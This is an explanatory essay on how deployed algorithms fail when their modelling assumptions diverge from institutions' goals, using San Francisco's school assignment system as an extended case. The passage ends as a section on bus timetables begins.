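# Why deployed algorithms fail when their modelling assumptions do not match institutions' goals and practices

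## What is a modelling assumption, and when does it cause a failure?

Schools, bus companies, courts and benefit offices use algorithms to assign places, draw up timetables, estimate risks and apply rules. An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns inputs into an output. It works only on a description of people and locations that its designers have made simple enough to compute with. Any guarantee about the output holds only as far as that description matches reality. Research on these mismatches draws on computer science, economics, sociology and the philosophy of science.

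Four kinds of algorithm are common in institutions. A *matching algorithm* assigns people to places using the people's ranked preferences and the places' priorities. A city that lets families apply to any public school can use one to assign seats based on each family's ranked list and each school's priorities, such as priority for applicants with a sibling already there. A *scheduling algorithm* arranges tasks in time, as when a bus company computes a timetable from its routes and the number of drivers on duty. A *predictive model* uses records of past cases to estimate something unknown, such as the chance that a loan applicant will default. A *coded administrative rule* is a regulation written as a program, such as a housing office's software that refuses an allowance to any household whose reported income exceeds a limit.

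### The parts of a model

*Abstraction* means leaving out details of a situation so that an algorithm can compute on the rest. A timetable program doesn't need the colour of the buses. It probably also leaves out the passenger who needs the ramp, and that omission may matter. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) points out that abstraction always involves assumptions about what is necessary. A *modelling assumption* is a statement about the world that must be true, or nearly true, for an algorithm's promised result to follow.

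Suppose the bus company allows 20 seconds at each of 30 stops, ten minutes in all. The 20 is a *parameter*, a number the designers set. The modelling assumption behind it is that passengers get on and off in about 20 seconds. If they need 50 seconds at the ten stops nearest a hospital, the bus finishes five minutes late, even though the program's arithmetic is correct.

Two more terms describe what the algorithm is for. The *objective* is the quantity that designers build an algorithm to make as large or as small as possible. A *constraint* is a condition that any solution must meet. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, discuss a method for ranking search results that shows how these parts fit together. Let W(i, j) be the usefulness of showing item i in position j, and let x(i, j) be 1 if the algorithm puts the item there and 0 if it does not.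 The objective is to make the sum of W(i, j) · x(i, j), over all items and positions, as large as possible. The constraint is that for every property p and every cut-off k,

L(k, p) ≤ number of items with property p among the first k ≤ U(k, p).

The bounds L and U are parameters. If k is 10 and L is 3, for example, at least three of the first ten pictures in a search for "doctor" must show women. There is no mathematical reason to prefer three to four. Judson and Feigenbaum call the choice a subjective social and political question that enters the formula as a number.

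A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can measure directly. A bus company cannot observe how many people want to travel, so it counts tickets. Using ticket counts adds the assumption that few people give up and walk because the bus is full. In a predictive model, the proxy is often the *target variable*, the recorded outcome that designers train the model to predict, such as a missed court hearing in place of an intention to flee.

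### Where designers draw the boundary

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace a family of failures in fair machine learning to the boundary that designers draw around their system. Researchers in this field try to build predictive models that treat groups of people fairly. Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a black box with inputs, outputs and a relation between them, and these researchers have tried to make fairness a property of the box. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a court or an employer's hiring process, of which the model is only one component, and they call ascribing fairness to the model an "abstraction error".

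Designers can draw the boundary in three places. The *algorithmic frame* contains only representations of the data and labels for the outcomes, and designers ask how accurately the model predicts the labels on the training data and on new data of the same kind. They rarely question the data and labels, although these were often chosen because they happened to be available. Designers cannot define fairness within this frame, because the model's only task is to capture the relation between data and labels. The *data frame* also includes the inputs and outputs, so designers can check whether the records are skewed, and can correct them or add a mathematical measure of fairness. The *sociotechnical frame* adds the people and institutions that act on the output.

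Selbst and colleagues' main example is a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court hearing. In the algorithmic frame, the tool is good if its scores match the record of missed hearings. In the data frame, designers can also examine how that record was produced and whom it covers. A judge then decides whether the defendant goes free, pays bail or stays in jail. Neither frame includes that decision, which is where Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness has to be assessed.

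"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five traps. The *framing trap* is the failure to model the whole system over which a goal such as fairness should hold. For example, the vendor of a risk assessment tool may guarantee that certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk will keep racial disparity in treatment below some percentage. The guarantee no longer holds when judges depart from the tool's recommendations, as they often do.

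Designers fall into the *portability trap* when they move a tool to a setting with different needs. Machine learning encourages such moves because it groups problems by type of task, so predicting who will reoffend and predicting who will default on a loan both count as classification. The paper cites the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who found that light bulbs and generators developed in France failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Statistical techniques for adapting a model to a new place help only partly, because they represent the new place as a different distribution of the same features and labels.

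The *formalism trap* is the replacement of a concept with a formula that cannot fully express it. Under a guideline used by American employment regulators, it is a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Researchers turned this guideline into a mathematical measure of discrimination, but in law it is only the first step. The employer may answer that the selection test is job-related and necessary to the business, and the complainant may reply that a less discriminatory alternative would have served equally well. Formulas can also conflict with one another. ProPublica objected that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, had different error rates for different groups, while its maker, Northpointe, defended it as equally accurate for each. Mathematics can prove that two such definitions are incompatible, but it cannot determine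 which one to use.

The *ripple effect trap* is the failure to foresee how a tool will change the setting it enters. When two otherwise identical hospitals brought in CT scanners, the machines became a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who could operate them and interpret the results. A tool can also change which values an institution emphasizes. A dangerousness score bears on incapacitation, one of at least seven accepted reasons for punishment. Because that reason has a number attached, it may crowd out rehabilitation and the others. Selbst and colleagues warn of this possibility but do not claim to have measured it.

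The last trap is the *solutionism trap*, the failure to consider that the best remedy may involve no technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release by default everyone who faces a nonviolent charge. It would then need no risk score for them. Designers who start with a tool and widen their model step by step never consider this option, so the paper recommends working through the traps in reverse, starting with whether to build anything.

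One worry is that the sociotechnical frame has no natural boundary. The paper concedes that modelling everyone involved with a tool would lose the benefits of abstraction, and it requires only that the boundary include at least one technical and one social element. This leaves open which social element to include. The paper also argues from examples and earlier sociology of technology, so it doesn't show how often each trap occurs in practice.

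Most of the argument also applies outside fair machine learning. A model cannot guarantee that a court is fair, because the court's fairness also depends on things outside the model, and a timetable program cannot guarantee punctual buses for the same reason. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) applies the idea of the algorithmic frame to matching algorithms in its study of San Francisco's school assignment system, which the city's school board voted to redesign. A matching algorithm has no labels or training data, so the contrast between the algorithmic frame and the data frame does not apply directly. The narrow question for a matching algorithm is whether the procedure has its proven properties, such as being *strategy-proof*, which means that nobody can get a better place by misstating their preferences. The wider question is whether families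 can form and report the preferences that the proof assumes. The formalism trap is the least general of the five traps, because it matters most where the goal is contested, as equity and need are, and less where the goal is a bus that arrives on time.

A system with a well-placed boundary can still fail if the people on either side of it expect different things. Robertson and colleagues cite a 2017 argument by Eric Baumer, who works on human-centred algorithm design, that algorithmic systems can break down when designers and the people affected do not share an understanding of the system's goals and limitations. For example, a designer may intend a score of seven out of ten to summarise how often similar people missed a hearing in the past. A clerk who reads it as a verdict on the person at the counter has misunderstood it, even though every statement in the model may be true.

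### Choices that remain after the modelling

Arguments about algorithms usually concern how designers represented the problem. Judson and Feigenbaum identify three sorts of technical choices that are made later and that lawyers and officials seldom see.

One kind of modelling assumption is the heuristic model, a simplification that researchers adopt because the mathematics is too hard without it, whether or not it is realistic. When they cannot prove that an algorithm is correct, they replace part of it with something simpler and prove that the simplified version is correct. Cryptographers rely on such proofs, even though in some contrived cases the same method produces proofs that insecure designs are secure.

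Another kind is what the two authors call a separable assumption, whose truth does not depend on the application. Their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In those crashes, the control software responded to sensor readings that misrepresented the aircraft's flight. An engineer can check whether a sensor measures accurately without connecting it to anything. Nobody can check that way whether 20 seconds is long enough at a bus stop, because the answer depends on the stop. On this account, modelling assumptions concern whether the designers are solving the right problem, while separable assumptions concern whether their solution to the problem as modelled is correct.

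Parameters are the third sort, and often the most consequential. The law requires the US Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential, and for the 2020 census the Bureau did so with differential privacy, a method that adds calibrated random noise to published statistics. A parameter, ε, sets how much privacy may be lost, and a higher ε means more accurate counts and weaker protection. The Bureau set it at 19.61 overall. Lawsuits and a long public debate followed. The most vocal critics accepted the idea of trading accuracy for privacy but objected to the balance the Bureau chose. The parameter was awkward to debate in public because 19.61 means nothing to a person without training in the method, unlike a rule such as "at least three of the first ten", which a legislature can discuss. Judson and Feigenbaum add that a number in a formula seems mathematically necessary even when it is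 based on a social judgement.

American export controls on encryption in the 1990s are a stark example. The government required exporters to use short keys, which made products breakable even though their designs were secure in theory. The algorithm and the model of the attacker stayed the same, but changing one parameter, the key length, was enough to defeat the customer's purpose in buying encryption.

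### When the assumption is to blame

Some assumptions are false from the start. The bus company never timed boarding near the hospital, and its 20-second figure was wrong on the first day. The designers of San Francisco's system expected families to already have preferences over all the city's schools. Anyone who checks can find such errors before launch.

Other assumptions become false later. Twenty seconds may have been enough until a clinic opened halfway along the route. Similarly, *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) notes that a computer model of storm surges may serve American hurricane forecasters reliably "in a climate like today's", but that does not guarantee it will be reliable in a different one. Testing before launch cannot detect later changes, so the institution has to keep measuring after launch.

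In the remaining case, the description of the world is accurate but the algorithm still does not serve the institution. Suppose the buses run exactly on time, but the company set the program to use as few buses as possible, while the council paid for it so that hospital staff could reach the early shift. The false assumption is that the program's objective matches the council's goal, and checking the program's description of the world for accuracy will not reveal the mismatch. Robertson and colleagues report a similar criticism from Hitzig, who examined the theory behind school matching. In that theory, the ideal outcome is that every student gets their first choice. Economists often present this outcome as objectively optimal, but it is one of many ways to distribute places and may not be what a district wants.

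Algorithms also fail for reasons unrelated to their assumptions. An assumption caused a failure if correcting it alone, with the same code, data and staff conduct, would have prevented the harm. If the company enters the measured boarding times, reruns the program and gets a timetable that its drivers can keep, the assumption caused the failure. If the program reads every 50 as a 5, entering the right times will not help, and the fault is a coding error. If a surveyor wrote down 400 metres between two stops that are four kilometres apart, the fault is bad data. If a dispatcher ran the school-holiday timetable in term time, against instructions, the fault is misuse.

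Software engineers have terms for part of this. In a 1997 paper on requirements engineering, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished what the customer requires, what the programmers must build, and what everyone assumes is true of the surroundings. Course notes from the University of Waterloo define their two basic terms, the *environment* and the *machine*. The environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project, and the machine is the computer-based system that developers will build and connect to it. A false modelling assumption is a mistake about the environment rather than a coding error in the machine, so programmers can test the machine for years without finding it.

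We need the test because a false assumption in a failed system may not have caused the failure. Mothilal and colleagues, who interviewed practitioners about how they handle assumptions, treat an assumption as a premise in an argument whose conclusion is some goal of the project. If a premise is false, the conclusion loses support but may still be true.

When two faults are each enough to make the bus late, correcting only one leaves the bus late, so neither appears to be a cause under the test. The solution is to correct both and then put each back in turn. It can also be hard to tell bad data from a false assumption. A miscounted ticket is bad data, but if the count is correct and understates demand because full buses leave people behind, the problem is the assumption that ticket counts are a good proxy for demand.

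Misuse is the most contentious verdict because it shifts blame from designers to staff. If the designers expected dispatchers to check the school calendar every morning, but no dispatcher has time to, the designers made a false assumption, even if the manual clearly states the duty. It seems fair to call a failure misuse only if staff could reasonably have followed the instructions. It is also easier to test the effect of correcting an assumption on a timetable than on a policy. A company can recompute a timetable overnight, but if a school district had corrected its beliefs about families, the families might have behaved differently too, so the district could only estimate the result.

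### If every model simplifies

A standard objection to blaming assumptions is that if all models are wrong, successful algorithms rest on false assumptions too, so finding one in a failed algorithm does not explain the failure. The premise comes from the statistician George Box, who said, "All models are wrong, but some are useful." *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), a post on the blog of the software company SAS, traces the remark to a paper that Box gave at a conference in April 1978 and published the next year. In a later book with Norman Draper, Box applied it to a polynomial that approximates a true curve, which is not necessarily less useful for being an approximation.

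The objection succeeds against anyone who faults an algorithm merely for simplifying. But Box did not think all errors were equally important. In *Aspects of scientific method*, part of a 1976 paper, he told scientists to worry only about the errors that matter: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." We still need a way to tell which errors those are.

Parker judges a model by its purpose. She defines a model as adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. One lucky success does not establish adequacy, and success at some other task may be no evidence of it. Adequacy depends jointly on the thing modelled, the user, the method of use, the background circumstances and the goal. A model can therefore represent its subject very well and still fail, for example because its equations are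 so complex that users cannot pick out the explanation they need. Extra realism can also make a model less useful by slowing it down. Researchers who compared water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands needed a model that ran fast enough to explore many courses of action within a five-year programme.

On this view, the same false assumption can be harmless in one use and cause a failure in another. A bus timetable program that treats every road as flat will probably work well enough in a hilly town. If the bus company makes the same assumption when estimating the range of its electric buses, some will run out of charge on a hill. Parker's *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes climate scientists reasoning this way. They gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but still used them to estimate certain other variables.

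So the reply to the objection holds, provided somebody has settled what the purpose is. Parker notes that people often state purposes ambiguously, and that an evaluator has to choose a reading first. Wallis (2026) raises a harder problem in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for a purpose can stop being a good standard of evaluation when the people who produce data are separate from those who use it. Institutions that buy their algorithms are often in a similar position. A vendor that sells one risk score to many counties cannot check it against purposes the counties have not yet settled, and neither can the counties.

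## Why did San Francisco's school assignment algorithm not integrate its schools?

From the 2011–12 school year, San Francisco's school district let families apply to any public elementary school in the city. Its written policy had three main goals: to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved students in the same schools, to give students equitable access to what the schools offered, and to be transparent at every stage. In 2018 the school board found that segregation had increased. The mathematical guarantees in the theory behind the district's algorithm did not cover integration.

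### What the algorithm guarantees

The district began with a version of *top trading cycles*, a matching algorithm in which children in effect trade their priorities. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla apply to three schools, Hill, Lake and Park, each with one seat. Ana has the highest priority at Hill because she lives next to it. Ben has the highest priority at Lake, and Carla has the highest at Park. Ana likes Lake best, then Hill, then Park. Ben and Carla both like Hill best, then Lake, then Park.

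In each round, every child points to their favourite school among those with a seat left, and every school points to the remaining child with the highest priority there. Ana points to Lake, Lake points to Ben, Ben points to Hill, and Hill points to Ana, which forms a loop. Each child in a loop gets the school they are pointing to, so Ana goes to Lake and Ben to Hill. Carla was also pointing to Hill, but it is now full, so in the second round she gets Park, the only school left.

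Economists call this result *efficient*, which means that nobody can get a school they like better unless somebody else gets one they like less. The algorithm is also strategy-proof. Carla cannot get into Lake by ranking it first, because Lake still points to Ben and the loop between Ana and Ben closes without her. A child also loses nothing by ranking a popular school first, since any trade open to the child in one round stays open until the child takes it. Families with time to study the odds therefore gain no advantage by doing so.

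The result can still look unfair. Ben gets the seat at Hill even if Carla lives nearer and so has second priority there, because he traded his priority at Lake for Ana's at Hill. *Deferred acceptance*, the other algorithm in common use, prevents this. Children apply to schools in the order of their lists. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to the next school on their lists. Here Hill rejects Ben in favour of Carla, Ben takes Lake from Ana, and Ana takes Hill from Carla, who ends up at Park. No child has lost a seat to someone with lower priority, but Ana and Ben each have their second choice and would both prefer to swap. Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof, but a district that chooses it gives up some efficiency.

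*Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the district used a modified form of top trading cycles from 2010 to 2018. This version selected loops to maximise the number of students who improved their assignment, which made it neither strategy-proof nor free of complaints like Carla's. The district switched to deferred acceptance in 2019 on the advice of the same team, based at Stanford University. The guarantee that honest lists are best therefore did not cover the program used for most of the period in dispute. In requirements engineering terms, this was a fault in the machine rather than the environment.

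Even a perfect implementation would not have solved the main problem. Suppose a city has two schools with a hundred seats each. A hundred children from one ethnic group live in the east and rank East School first, and a hundred from another group live in the west and rank West School first. Both top trading cycles and deferred acceptance give every child their first choice. The assignment is efficient and nobody could have gained by lying about their preferences, but the schools are completely segregated. Changing the priorities would make no difference, because priorities matter only when more children want a school than it can hold. O'Keeffe, a district official, similarly told San Francisco Public Press that racially isolated choices limit how much diversity any choice mechanism can create.

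### What the district expected of families

Robertson and colleagues compared what the district wanted with how families used the system. They interviewed 13 parents by phone between February and August 2020 and analysed 128 posts by 83 people with first-hand experience, taken from 12 Reddit threads about the "school lottery". They also studied the 2017 kindergarten applications of 4,594 children, which a local journalist had obtained through a public records request. The data included each family's ranked list, the school the algorithm assigned and the school where the child enrolled. From the district's documents the researchers drew four values: transparency, equity, school quality and community. For each value, they examined the theoretical promise, the assumptions behind it and what happened in practice.

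The researchers recruited parents for the interviews through email and Facebook groups. Of the 12 who described their backgrounds, one reported a low income, none was Black, and all had a parent with a bachelor's degree in their household. The interviews are evidence that well-educated parents found the system bewildering, but they cannot explain why low-income or Black families chose as they did, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The application records, however, cover everyone who applied.

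In theory the system was transparent because the algorithm follows explicit rules, so the district can explain any result. This theory assumes that families know which schools they prefer, and that they will find, understand and believe the explanation. None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood how the algorithm worked. Many parents thought it was mostly or entirely random, although chance only broke ties between children with the same priority. Parents had to compare 72 schools to form a list, and one likened the school tours to a full-time job. Another heard from some parents to list as many schools as possible, and from others that listing only two would improve the odds. Parents who disliked their result could enter later rounds, and Reddit users recommended going to the enrolment office repeatedly or staying on waiting lists up to ten days into the school year.

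Robertson and colleagues treat tactical lists as a departure from what theory predicts. But if Allman and colleagues are right about the modified algorithm, the parents who suspected that tactics could help were correct, whether or not their own tactics worked. It is unclear how much tactical ranking distorted the lists. The Stanford team got similar results when it estimated families' preferences from the 2014–18 lists and from the 2019–20 lists, when the algorithm was strategy-proof, so either tactical ranking was modest before the switch or families continued it afterwards.

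The application records are weak evidence that advantaged families gamed the system more. The district gave priority to children from the census tracts with the lowest test scores. These children made up about 15% of applicants, and only siblings of current students ranked above them. Priority students listed 5.5 schools on average, while others listed 11.6 and white students 16.5. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the longer lists may reflect strategy, but they also give a simpler explanation. Priority students had little reason to list many schools, because 96% of them got their first choice. A family reporting its true preferences would also submit a long list if it faced poor odds and found many schools acceptable. Counting entries cannot detect the classic tactic of leaving out or demoting a popular school.

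Allman and colleagues found that in 2018–19 white students listed 15.9 programmes on average, Asian students 7.3, Latino students 6.1 and African American students 3.4. The gaps by race and income remained after they took priority into account. Anecdotal evidence led them to suspect that differences in information, time and understanding of the process contributed. List lengths are probably better evidence of unequal participation than of gaming.

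The promise of equity depended on the same lists. Any child could apply to any school, and underserved children had high priority. The priority worked very well by the measure that matching algorithms maximise, since priority students got their first choice much more often than other students, only 58% of whom did. Yet priority students enrolled in schools where, on average, 45.0% of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% at the schools where other students enrolled. The policy relied on the false assumption that priority students would want, and be able, to attend the schools in greatest demand. One parent without a car described being offered a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council had warned that Black students still met racism in racially diverse classrooms, which gives a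 family good reason not to rank a high-scoring school first.

The records are not enough to determine which of these reasons mattered most. Test scores are only a rough proxy for opportunity, because they reflect who attends a school as well as how well it teaches. The policy did move priority students to schools with markedly better results than their local ones, but it still left them about 12 percentage points behind everyone else. About three-quarters of priority students enrolled outside the priority tracts, and at the average school in their own neighbourhoods, only 31.6% of third graders met the standard. Some of the benefit may have gone to well-off newcomers in gentrifying tracts, because priority was based on address.

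Some economists also expected choice to raise school quality. Parag Pathak argued that schools would have to compete for applicants, and that families' lists would help a district decide where to intervene or which schools to close. For this to work, families have to judge quality accurately, and unpopular schools need the means to improve. Parents in the study relied heavily on other parents' opinions and on published ratings that closely follow a school's resources and demographics. Some Reddit users said that advantaged parents dismissed good schools because of racist and class stereotypes. Popular schools had too many applicants while others struggled to fill their places, and enrolments ranged from 100 to nearly 700. A district that closed the least requested schools would often close those that serve poor students of colour.

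To serve the fourth value, community, the district gave children some priority at a school if they lived in its *attendance area*, the neighbourhood around it. This helps only if the school can hold the local children who want to attend. The district could have checked that assumption with simple arithmetic, since some of the areas it had drawn contained more children than seats. Parents near popular schools were angry when their children missed out on a local place, but many other families did not want one. In 2013–14, 54% of kindergarten applicants left their attendance-area school off their lists.

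### Did the algorithm make segregation worse?

Segregation rose after 2011, but the algorithm may not have caused the rise. San Francisco was gentrifying, and nearly 20% of the families who took part in school choice eventually opted for private or charter schools. Either of these could have changed the mix of students under any assignment rule.

A better test compares the actual schools with the ones the same children would have attended under a different rule. The San Francisco Unified School District's page *What’s Happening With Student Assignment* reports a 2016 staff analysis that did this. It found that elementary schools were more segregated by race and academic performance than they would otherwise have been, and the district concluded that families' choices were making residential segregation worse. The Stanford team's result was less damning of the existing system. It simulated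 a policy that assigned every child to the neighbourhood school and then let families apply elsewhere, and found that this did not improve diversity. The two findings are compatible, because families in the Stanford simulation could still choose a school outside their neighbourhood.

Both analyses concern choice, and the algorithm only processes the lists that families submit. The priorities also matter, though a small change to them may do little. In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, simulated a proposal to put local children ahead of those from low-scoring tracts. According to San Francisco Public Press' *school board stalls on effort to address racial isolation*, Kasman found that racial isolation would rise only slightly, because the change would affect a few dozen students. Rachel Norton, a board member who had co-written the proposal, gave the simulation little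 weight because parents might choose differently under new rules, an objection that applies to every simulation of this kind.

As Robertson and colleagues state, the district's expectation of integration depended on the assumption that the applicants to each school would reflect the city's racial and economic diversity. They did not. If they had, the same program with the same priorities would have produced far more mixed schools. The false assumption therefore explains why the algorithm failed to integrate the schools, but this does not mean that the algorithm segregated them.

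### The objective as a theory of justice

An algorithm that follows segregated preference lists is working as designed, so some critics question its objective instead. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, identify three assumptions behind preference-based systems: that people have fixed preferences over the options, that those preferences express everything relevant about their needs, and that some way of combining people's preferences shows what is best for the group.

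San Francisco's experience counts against all three assumptions. Parents formed their preferences from tours, ratings and friends' opinions. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted the district to create strong programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods and protect local children's access to them, which parents could not express by ranking existing schools. Robertson and Salehi argue that the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had received their first choice. They suggest that families might instead state how much they value factors such as distance or language teaching, or help set the order of the priorities.

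The economist Zoë Hitzig has made the most philosophical version of this criticism. In Robertson and Salehi's account, she argues that the emphasis on satisfying preferences efficiently presupposes equality of opportunity as a principle of distributive justice. Roughly, this means that a distribution is fair if everyone had the same chance to get what they wanted, even if they end up with very different things. An economist can prove that an assignment is efficient, but not that a district owes its children an efficient assignment. A district might believe that the worst-served children should get the most resources, or that children of different races should learn together, and an efficient assignment can violate both principles.

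Economists can reasonably reply that matching theory does not dictate who gets the best schools. The district decides who has priority and can reserve seats for particular groups. Efficiency then requires only that the algorithm not miss a chance to make one child better off without making another worse off. This reply is less convincing about integration, because the theory measures efficiency by how each child ranks their own school and so leaves out any benefit that children bring to their classmates. To integrate the two schools in the example above, the district would have to send some children to their second choice, which the theory counts as a loss for them with no gain for anyone else. Equality of opportunity was also missing in practice, since some families could not reach, research or safely attend the schools they were free to rank.

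### What economists have tried

Many economists accept that families do not behave as the proofs assume. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied applications to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, where deferred acceptance assigns the places. Applicants often ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding, although the funding had no conditions. Nobody gains from such a ranking, so these applicants had probably misunderstood the system. In experiments that Robertson and Salehi cite, Tingting Ding and Andrew Schotter found that advice from people's social networks strongly influences whether they report their preferences truthfully.

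Mistaken beliefs about admission chances can harm families even when they rank schools honestly. In a 2022 paper on school choice in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, Felipe Arteaga, Adam Kapor and colleagues found that Chilean applicants underestimated the risk of getting no place and so stopped looking for schools too soon. When the researchers warned applicants that their lists were risky, about 22% added schools, which cut their risk of going unplaced by 58%. Robertson and colleagues likewise recommend telling San Francisco's families their chances of admission. This would probably reduce anxiety and help families with short lists, but it would not integrate the schools unless it also changed which schools each group applied to.

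Seat reserves address integration directly. Under a *minority reserve*, a school gives minority students higher priority for a set number of seats, but anyone may take the seats they leave empty. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that replacing a cap on majority students with such a reserve leaves every student at least as well off. But a reserve can leave some minority students worse off than having no policy, because a majority student who loses a seat to the reserve may take a minority student's place at another school.

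The Stanford team combined reserves with geography. It divided the city into zones and let families choose only among the schools in their own zone. Let c(j) be the number of school seats in neighbourhood j and n(j) the number of students there, and let x(j, z) be 1 if neighbourhood j belongs to zone z and 0 if it does not. The program makes y as large as possible, subject to

Σ (c(j) − n(j)) · x(j, z) ≥ y for every zone z,

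where the sum runs over all neighbourhoods. The largest possible y is the surplus of seats in the worst-supplied zone, so the program protects the zone with the greatest shortage. Further constraints keep each zone in one piece and keep its share of students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, a common measure of poverty, close to the district's average.

Schools within a balanced zone can still be unbalanced, because families choose among them. The team used families' past lists to estimate how much they valued short distances, siblings at the same school and teaching in their home language. These values give each programme p a score u(p), and the probability that a family ranks p first is e^u(p) divided by the sum of e^u(q) over all programmes q. The team simulated families' lists with this model, cut each list to seven programmes because that length best reproduced the real assignments,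 and ran deferred acceptance with 100 different sets of lottery numbers. It compared zones, zones with reserves, and a system that kept citywide choice but gave much stronger priority to disadvantaged neighbourhoods. In the table, high-poverty schools are those where the share of students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch is more than 15% above the district's average.

| | Actual, 2018–19 | Zones | Zones with reserves | Citywide choice, new priorities |
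|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American, Latino and Pacific Islander students in high-poverty schools | 29% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| African American students in high-poverty schools | 26% | 16% | 20% | 9.1% |
| Average distance to school, in miles | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| Students who got one of their top three programmes | 80% | 64% | 59% | 74% |

Zones alone achieved little, since choice segregated the schools inside each zone again. In the last column, with the same estimated preferences and no limit on choice, new priorities cut the concentration of minority students in high-poverty schools by more than half. Segregated preferences made integration difficult in San Francisco, but the district's parameters also contributed to the failure. However, the new priorities would have sent more children to distant schools that they had ranked low.

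Allman and colleagues describe the choice between these policies as a value judgment for policymakers. The board ranked diversity first among its goals, followed by predictability and proximity, and did not count choice as a goal. It preferred zones with reserves, but the new priorities would have worked better for African American students because the gains from reserves went mainly to Latino students.

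Later simulations were less encouraging. *Optimization Meets Participation*, by Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, compared several zone maps with a simulation of the 2023–24 policy, under which 18.6% of African American, Latino and Pacific Islander students attended high-poverty schools. The share fell to 14.9% with six zones but rose to 21% with ten and 23.8% with eighteen. The paper says that the six-zone and seven-zone maps each reduced both this share and the number of high-poverty schools. Its figures support this only for the six-zone map, since the seven-zone map averaged 13.1 high-poverty schools, compared with 12.4 under the existing policy.

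All these estimates are based on the assumption that families' tastes are fixed. The 2022 simulations also did not account for families leaving the public schools because they disliked their zone, and Allman and colleagues warn that the policy could therefore perform worse than predicted.

### From the lottery to neighbourhood schools

In December 2018, the school board voted unanimously to begin developing a replacement for the algorithm. Robertson and colleagues describe this vote as a decision to stop using the algorithm, but according to the press release from SFUSD (2018), the resolution did not immediately change the system. On 8 December 2020, the board approved a zone-based policy by 6–1. According to SFUSD's *SF Board of Education Approves New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Students* (2020), the policy did not yet include zone boundaries, an assignment algorithm or the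 categories for measuring diversity. It could start in 2022–23 at the earliest.

The district has never used the zones. It postponed them several times, and by October 2022 it was aiming to introduce them in 2026–27. In 2025 the superintendent, Maria Su, told The Frisc, a local news site, that staff were not working on the change. The pandemic had caused the first delay. A plan to close schools caused the next, because any closure would force the researchers to redraw the map. The district also had to cut $113 million from its budget. By May 2026 the planned start was 2028–29, according to the advocacy group GrowSF (2026).

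On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5–2 for a different plan. Each child will be guaranteed a place at a school near home, and families will be able to apply elsewhere only for certain citywide options, such as language immersion and schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade. The board rejected an alternative that would have let families apply to any school with free seats. Of the nearly 3,000 people who answered a district survey, 72% said the alternative would meet their needs, and 48% said the same of the plan that passed (Maxwell 2026, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*). The October vote only set a direction. The final vote is scheduled for 13 April 2027 (SFUSD 2026), and the lottery will continue until the new system begins with students who enrol for 2028–29.

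The old system relied on families to choose schools outside their neighbourhoods. The new one removes most of that choice, so a typical school's intake will largely reflect the area inside its boundary. Because San Francisco's neighbourhoods are segregated, the plan can integrate schools only if the new boundaries join neighbourhoods that differ from each other, which is difficult when each area has to be small enough to keep children near home. In the Stanford simulations, smaller zones generally did worse on diversity, which suggests that areas with one school each may also do poorly. The simulations did not test the new plan directly, however, because the researchers kept citywide choice when they redrew the city into 59 single-school areas.

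The board's case for the plan rests more on the quality of schools than on who attends them. Commissioner Matt Alexander argued that the lottery lets some families escape schools without solving those schools' problems. Su told KQED, in *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026), that "the school down the street should be a good option and a certain one." The African American Parent Advisory Council had urged a similar principle, that the district should bring good programmes to underserved children instead of moving the children. The district has promised to invest in every neighbourhood, starting with the most underserved, and the board expects to consider an investment plan in April along with the detailed policy.

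If the money does not arrive or does not work, the children who had priority under the lottery could lose the most, because many of them used school choice to attend schools with better results than their local ones. Parents at the October meeting feared that fewer choices would hurt lower-income families and the southeast of the city. Boehm (2026), in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, reports that many families doubt the promise to invest in all schools.

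The plan also assumes that families will stay where the district puts them. Some already leave for private schools, and a guaranteed place at a school they dislike may lead more to do so. Others can move house, and Allman and colleagues warned in 2022 that any assignment by location could encourage families to sort themselves by neighbourhood. If enough of them do, schools that the boundaries integrate in 2028 will be less integrated a few years later.

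## Why do computed timetables and bus routes fail in use?

A program that plans school buses takes most of its inputs from officials, whereas San Francisco's school assignment algorithm took its main inputs from families. Officials must state how far a child may walk, how long a bus waits at each stop and how early it should reach the school. If they get these wrong, the program can produce a timetable that no driver can keep. The program also needs an objective, and families may refuse a timetable even if it meets that objective perfectly. Louisville, Boston and San Francisco used optimisation to redesign bus routes or school hours between 2017 and 2023, with very different results.

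### From children's homes to a bus timetable

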